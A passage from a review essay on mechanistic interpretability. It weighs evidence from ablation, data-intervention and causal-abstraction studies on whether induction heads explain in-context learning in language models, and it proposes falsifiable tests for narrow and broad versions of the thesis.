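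Few-shot performance did not improve to match. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best Bi-Induct model was within 0.3 percentage points of the natural-text model at every size. On 19 simpler tasks from Todd and colleagues, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the models were comparable at the two smaller sizes, but the natural-text model was clearly better at a billion parameters.

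Sabry and Belz use these results to distinguish a mechanism's signature from its load-bearing role. A signature is a sign that the mechanism is present, here a head that attends to the right place on repeated random tokens. A mechanism is load-bearing if the model's performance depends on it. A prefix-matching score can only detect the signature. To test whether the heads were load-bearing, they removed the highest-scoring heads in each layer and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random heads. The table gives the change in accuracy on the 19 simpler tasks as a percentage of the intact model's accuracy, first for induction heads and then for random heads.

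| Training data | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
| Forward copies | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| Backward copies | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| Both directions | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

Removing induction heads hurt the natural-text model most at every size. Sabry and Belz conclude that training on natural text produces a few induction heads that the model relies on, whereas Bi-Induct distributes their function across more heads that can substitute for one another.

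The distinction is sound, but the evidence for this conclusion is shaky. Removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model *raised* its accuracy by 17%, so the measurements must be noisy. Subtracting the effect of removing random heads also changes the ranking at half a billion parameters, where induction heads then matter more in the forward-copy model (14.1 points) than in the natural-text model (10.4).

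Sabry and Belz also describe removing the top 2% of heads in each layer, but no layer has more than 24 heads, so they always remove exactly one per layer, or 4% to 8% of all heads. This includes the highest-scoring head in layers that have no real induction heads. They did not check whether any of the removed heads were also function-vector heads, which Yin and Steinhardt found can account for much of the damage in such experiments.

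Redundancy also makes the results harder to interpret. If two heads do the same job, removing one may barely reduce performance, even though the model needs that job done. A small drop after an ablation therefore shows that those particular heads are replaceable, but the model may still depend on copying.

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* states in its abstract that Bi-Induct reliably increases induction-head activity, but at a billion parameters the model trained on natural text had earlier and higher peaks. That model also did better on the simpler few-shot tasks. A supporter of the narrow thesis could point out that this result fits the thesis, since the model with the stronger induction heads performed better. The two smaller sizes give better evidence that a stronger signature need not help.

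Some of the difference may come from training on less natural text. All the Bi-Induct models had higher perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on ordinary writing. With forward copies, perplexity was 25.8 in the smallest models, compared with 21.8 without Bi-Induct, and 14.9 in the largest, compared with 14.1. The extra training on copying might have helped few-shot learning slightly, while the missing text harmed it by about as much.

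### Comparing the three experiments

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* and *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* seem to conflict mostly because they measure in-context learning differently. Both found that late-token loss improves when a model copies more and worsens when it copies less. Only *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* tested whether a model that copies less can still learn abstractive tasks, and it found that the model can. Together, the two papers support the narrow thesis for the token-loss difference. Hapax also supports it for tasks whose answers are in the prompt, but not for learning to produce new answers from examples.

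Bi-Induct adds less evidence, because the intervention was weak at the largest model size and replaced useful text. Its results are compatible with Chen, Luo and Pan's finding that extra repetition mainly changes when induction heads form. Sabry and Belz measured only finished models, after the share of snippets in the training data had fallen to zero, so they could have missed a temporary benefit earlier in training.

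All these models are small by current standards. Bi-Induct goes up to a billion parameters and Hapax to 2.8 billion, but the models that Chen, Luo and Pan retrained have at most 160 million. A link between copying and in-context learning at that size may not hold in larger models. In Yin and Steinhardt's experiments, it was in the smallest models that induction heads mattered about as much as function-vector heads.

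Small models also score so low that differences between them are hard to see. The standard billion-parameter model in the Hapax study got 0.7% of antonyms right, and the benchmark averages in the Bi-Induct study were all below 25%. Some in-context abilities may appear only in larger or longer-trained models, and Şahin and colleagues acknowledge that these abilities could depend on copying in ways their experiment cannot detect.

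## Which versions of the thesis can be tested

A supporter of the broad definition can accept the Hapax results and keep the 2022 thesis, because Hapax never discouraged abstract matching. That reply is reasonable only if some other result could count against the broad version. Such a result is fairly easy to describe for the behavioural and mechanistic versions.

### Three theses and what would refute them

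On the behavioural version, the heads that score high on prefix matching and copying with repeated random tokens account for most of in-context learning in large models, so removing them should take away more than half of it. Suppose a model has a token-loss difference of 0.4 nats. If a researcher removes every head above a cut-off chosen beforehand and the difference stays above 0.2, this version is false for that model and measure. Other heads can sometimes compensate for missing ones, so repeating the test with a looser cut-off makes it fairer.

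Saanum and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their chunks of random tokens. When they zeroed all the induction heads, the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted tokens at chance level. The 3-billion-parameter model still did better than chance, but much worse than before. Zeroing the same number of other heads made little difference. The behavioural version of the thesis passed this test, but the task rewards copying. Results can also differ between architectures. In the grown and looped models that Kapl and colleagues trained, induction heads eventually mattered more than function-vector heads for predicting later tokens, but not in their ordinary model.

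According to the mechanistic version, most in-context learning comes from heads that use information from previous-token heads to find their targets, and copy what they find. Removing whole heads doesn't isolate this mechanism. A researcher has to replace only the previous-token information in the later heads' keys with information from an unrelated text. If most in-context learning survives, the mechanistic version is false for that model, however well its heads score on random tokens. For example, a GPT-2 head that used pointer arithmetic would pass the random-token test but would still work after the replacement.

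Changing the architecture is another way to test the mechanism. Olsson and colleagues trained small models with "smeared keys", in which each head can mix the key at every position with the key from the position before:

k′ⱼ = σ(α) · kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own σ(α), a number between 0 and 1. The mixture gives a head information about the preceding token without a previous-token head, so even a one-layer model can perform induction. If induction causes the jump in in-context learning, the jump should appear in one-layer models, and perhaps earlier than usual in deeper ones. Both happened, and the experiment was a real test because it could easily have failed to show this. But it measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference, which the Hapax study later found to follow copying closely. The result is also better evidence for matching on the preceding token than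 for the two-head circuit, since smeared keys make the first head unnecessary.

A more complete test is possible in a very small model, because its training can be reduced to a short list of quantities. A large language model has no such list. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) tracks all 19 quantities that describe the training of a small transformer. Of the three that grow large, one makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the query attend to the right label, and the third outputs that label. Together they form an induction head, and the loss falls as they grow. When the other 16 were removed, the head still formed, and slightly faster.

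On the broad version, most in-context learning comes from circuits that find something similar in the context and complete the pattern with something similar. No observation could refute this, because Olsson and colleagues require only that the matched items be "similar in some space". A researcher can test the claim after specifying the space and how to measure similarity in it. If that measure ranks one example in a prompt as closest to the query, changing that example's answer should affect the model's answer more than changing any other example's. If it does not, the model is not doing nearest-neighbour completion with that measure on those prompts.

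### How one name joins three claims

The thesis can look better supported than it is when a writer moves between the definitions. Written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Induction heads use a previous-token head to find what followed the current token earlier, and copy it.
2. Large language models contain many induction heads.
3. Induction heads can translate, match templates and pick up other tasks from examples.
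4. So the two-head circuit explains most in-context learning in large language models.

Elhage and colleagues established the mechanism in the weights of two-layer models, so the opening premise is true of mechanistic induction heads. The claim about large models is true of heads that score high on random tokens, but researchers have not traced most of those heads' circuits. The claim about translation and templates covers a large part of in-context learning only if "induction head" includes any head that matches abstract patterns. The conclusion follows only if the term has the same meaning throughout the argument.

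To repair the argument, a researcher would have to show that the high-scoring heads in large models both use the two-head circuit and do the abstract matching. The 2022 definition settled neither point, and Feucht et al. and Yang et al. have since found that other heads do most of the abstract matching.

Even careful writers can shift from one definition to another. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, explain that an induction head searches for the earlier token most similar to the current one. But in their main example the two tokens are identical, and their diagram shows the exact-match circuit. They then suggest that even in a toy model, after a sentence about a cat sitting on a mat, "The dog" could prompt an induction head to repeat the sequence. The circuit in the diagram would not do this, because it would find no earlier "dog". An induction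 head could do it if its matching matrix gave "dog" and "cat" a high score, but someone would have to check whether the model's matrix does.

Barez and colleagues write that in larger models "the core principle remains the same": information moves across layers, and the model uses it to retrieve tokens by matching repeated sequences. This principle leaves out the previous-token head, and what remains is close to a description of the behaviour. Millière and Buckner warn against treating a re-description of what a system does as an explanation of how it does it.

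What counts as "mechanistic" or "behavioural" can also vary between papers. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* says that researchers should in principle identify induction heads "mechanistically", by showing that they match prefixes and copy, which are the two tests in the behavioural definition. The study then uses prefix matching alone as "a behavioral proxy".

### Choosing the similarity measure afterwards

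The broad version has a further problem, which remains even if everyone uses the term consistently. Suppose a prompt contains three labelled words, "lemon: 1", "shark: 2" and "ruby: 3", and ends with "canary:". Each example has something in common with the query:

| Example | Label | What it shares with "canary" |
|---|---|---|
| lemon | 1 | It is yellow |
| shark | 2 | It is an animal |
| ruby | 3 | It ends in "y" |

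If the model answers 2, it seems to have matched the animals; if 1, the colours; and if 3, the spelling. A researcher who chooses the similarity measure after seeing the answer can always report that the model found the nearest neighbour and completed the pattern.

This works even when the examples have nothing obvious in common with the query. Let x be the query and y the model's answer, and let xₖ and yₖ be the word and label in example k. Then define similarity as:

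s(x, xₖ) = 1 if yₖ = y, and 0 otherwise

If the model gives one of the labels in the prompt, the nearest example by this measure always has that label. The measure already includes the model's answer, so it can't explain why the model gave it.

If the researcher chooses the measure first and decides that only the kind of thing matters, the prediction is 2, and any other answer counts against it. A model that picked labels at random would match the prediction on one prompt a third of the time, but on 20 such prompts in a row only about once in 3.5 billion attempts.

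Many few-shot answers do not appear in the prompt, and then two similarities have to be chosen, one between the query and an earlier input, and one between the answer and that input's output. After "hot, cold" and "big, small", the query "fast" should produce "slow". If "fast" counts as similar to "hot" and "slow" as similar to "cold" because all four are adjectives, the wrong answer "quick" fits just as well. To single out "slow", the measure has to include being the opposite of the query. But the model had to work out from the examples that the task was to give opposites, so the similarity measure would already contain what the induction heads were meant to explain.

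*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) links good explanations in mechanistic interpretability to compression. A good explanation captures many observations by exploiting regularities in them. An explanation that uses a new similarity measure for every prompt compresses nothing, because listing the measures would take at least as much space as listing the answers.

A theorem about causal abstraction, a related method, shows that this kind of freedom can make a test uninformative. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm and choose a map that matches parts of a network's internal state to the algorithm's variables. They then swap those parts between inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any function, then under fairly weak assumptions every network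 fits every algorithm. In the paper's experiments, language models with random weights passed the swap test perfectly when the maps were flexible enough. The test used the indirect-object task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. Untrained models cannot do this task, so the maps must have supplied the structure.

The theorem does not prove that the broad thesis is empty, because it is about maps from internal states, not similarity between examples. But a similar remedy works here. Researchers can avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, though they must then assume that models store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues also found that the maps needed for a perfect fit became less complex as training went on. Researchers may therefore learn something about the model from how simple a map can be, even when they learn nothing from the fact that one exists.

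Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, respond to the theorem differently. They accept that a network with an elaborate map implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but deny that this need explain much. For them, a good explanation should also help to predict new cases. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether both pairs match or both differ. If she does this by comparing relations in general, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, that explanation was too broad. Similarly, "the model matches animals" explains something about the answer for "canary" if it also predicts the answer for "beetle".

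### The case for the broad usage

Olsson and colleagues were more careful than many later summaries of their work. They fixed a narrow definition before making any broad claim, then checked that each of their abstract heads passed the random-token test. They write that the comparison "is not a metaphor or a blurring of the definition". That is fair, because their claim that some heads chosen for literal copying also match abstract patterns could have been false. In the template task, they also decided in advance what counted as similar, since the categories they wrote into each line determined which earlier lines were correct matches.

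Olsson and colleagues also described their results as "only the beginnings of evidence". The rival explanation they found most compelling was that other heads that build on earlier heads might form at the same time as induction heads, and above some model size could together contribute more to in-context learning. The smeared-key experiment is some evidence against this explanation in small models, because a one-layer model has no earlier heads to build on, yet its in-context learning improved once it could perform induction. Olsson and colleagues did not think this settled the matter for large models. Function-vector heads partly fit the description of these other heads, though Yin and Steinhardt found that they appear much later in training than induction heads do.

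A loose concept can also be useful. Doctors often name a syndrome because several symptoms tend to occur together, before anyone knows the cause. The name helps because a patient with some of the symptoms is more likely to have the others. Olsson and colleagues used "induction head" in much this way before 2022, for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms. Philosophers use loose concepts too, and Geiger and colleagues treat "computational model" as a prototype concept, with clear examples but no sharp boundary.

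*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason to tolerate different definitions. It argues against assuming that a neural network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study the same living thing as molecules, cells, organs or a whole organism, depending on what they want to explain, and no level is the only real one. If the same is true of networks, there may be no deep fact about what an induction head is, and researchers can reasonably use different definitions for different purposes.

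But a single argument still can't switch definitions halfway through. Williams and colleagues discuss a similar confusion over the word "feature". Interpretability researchers use it both for something inside a model, such as a direction in its activations, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. Both uses are legitimate, but which properties a model represents is a different question from how it encodes them, and evidence about one does not automatically answer the other. Likewise, evidence about one of the three kinds of induction head does not automatically apply to the others.

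The broad usage has also helped researchers form hypotheses. The idea that heads copy tokens led Feucht and colleagues to look for heads that copy whole words, called concept heads. Ye and colleagues say the induction circuit gave them a testable hypothesis about off-by-one addition. These results are much stronger evidence that the concept is useful than that the 2022 thesis is true, and the discovery of concept heads counts against part of the thesis.

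### What makes an extension testable

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) includes falsifiability in its definition of the field. An extension of "induction head" to abstract matching can meet that standard if researchers fix the similarity measure in advance, select the heads using different data from the test data, predict a dissociation, and name a rival explanation.

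One testable claim is that certain heads learn to label words by finding the most similar example in the prompt and copying its label. A researcher could measure similarity with published ratings, which do not depend on the model's answers, or with the model's own vectors, provided the researcher chose the layer beforehand. The researcher would then select heads on prompts about, say, animals and tools, and test them on prompts about fruits and professions. If the researcher used the same prompts for both, some heads would look important just because they happened to do well on those prompts.

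The data used for selection can matter even for well-studied heads. Wang and colleagues named four induction heads in GPT-2 small, and two of them, 5.8 and 5.9, are missing from Yamagiwa and colleagues' list.

In a dissociation, an intervention harms one ability and spares another. In this experiment, removing the heads should make the model worse at labelling new words from examples but leave it able to answer direct questions about what those words mean. Without that second check, general damage to the model could be mistaken for a dissociation.

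An alternative to nearest-neighbour copying is that function-vector heads combine all the examples into a summary of the task. A researcher can compare the two accounts by changing only the label of the most similar example. The model should tend to give the changed label if it copies from the nearest neighbour, but the change should make little difference if the model relies on a summary of ten examples. An intermediate result would suggest that the model does some of both.

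A study of a different kind of head shows why it is important to test the rival by intervention. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) examined a method meant to find the attention heads responsible for social bias. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the heads' bias scores had a correlation of −0.95 with scores based only on response length. Based on this and several other correlations, the method appeared to have found heads that track length.

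Alam then kept ten of the selected heads fixed, wrote down four predictions and asked the same questions with prompts that called for longer or shorter answers. This broke the usual link between biased answers and short ones. Within the four prompt types, the correlation between the heads' score and answer length ranged from −0.68 to +0.22, which is hard to reconcile with heads that simply track length. Alam puts more weight on the shortest answers, where length explained only 1% of the variation in the score. But those answers were all short, so length was unlikely to explain much. Two of the four predictions failed, and Alam rejected the length explanation they were based on.

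Rejecting this rival did not show that the heads track bias, because the unfair answers in the short-answer prompts were almost exactly the answers that named a social group. The data could not distinguish tracking bias from tracking mentions of a group. Few-shot prompts have a similar problem when the right label always appears among the examples, because copying a label and working out the task then produce the same answer. The researcher needs prompts where the two give different answers, like the ones in the Hapax study that kept the right answer out of the examples.

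### An evidence ladder for claims about heads

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, sets out four kinds of evidence for the role of a head and arranges them as a ladder:

| Evidence | Test | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the head and see whether one behaviour suffers more than others | The behaviour depends on the head |
| Decodability | Train a simple classifier to identify the task from the head's output | The output contains information about the task |
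| Repair | Remove the head, then restore its normal output in the same prompt | The head's output matters at the restored positions |
| Transfer | Insert the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different computation | The output carries a computation that works in a new context |

Quirke tested heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer to clock-time problems by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 for other kinds of prompt. Restoring the leading head's output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Its output also contained readable information about the task. Many researchers would conclude from these results alone that the head selects the operation.

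Quirke then moved the head's output from an addition problem into a subtraction problem, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. As a control, Quirke used output from another subtraction problem, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer even more, by 1.338. The head had therefore carried over something general about the source prompt, not an instruction to add.

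In the main comparison, eight heads or sets of heads passed the tests for necessity, decodability and repair, but all eight failed the transfer test. Some had almost no effect on the new prompt, one made the source answer less likely, and others did no better than the controls.

These failures are evidence only to the extent that the test could have detected a success. Quirke checked this with a function vector, which raised success on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open. The same vector had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite comparison. In a small model trained for the purpose, a similar intervention could override an explicit instruction, but only one of three training runs produced a state suitable for the test. The full transfer test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type. Quirke therefore concludes that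 some of the four kinds of evidence can be present without the others, not that these models lack a transferable state.

Quirke did not test induction heads, and the transfer test would need some changes for them. If a researcher moves an induction head's output into another prompt and the model then predicts "sat", the output may only have carried over the copied token, which would happen however the head had found that token. Moving the record left by the previous-token head would be a more informative test of the mechanistic version. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the record at "sat" is "cat" and the record at "mat" is "the". If the researcher swaps these records in the induction head's keys, the head should attend to "mat" and make it the more likely next word.

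A similar experiment could test the broad version. The researcher could leave "cat" out of the records and put "kitten" beside "mat", then use a similarity measure fixed beforehand to predict how much more attention "mat" should receive than it would with "table" in place of "kitten".
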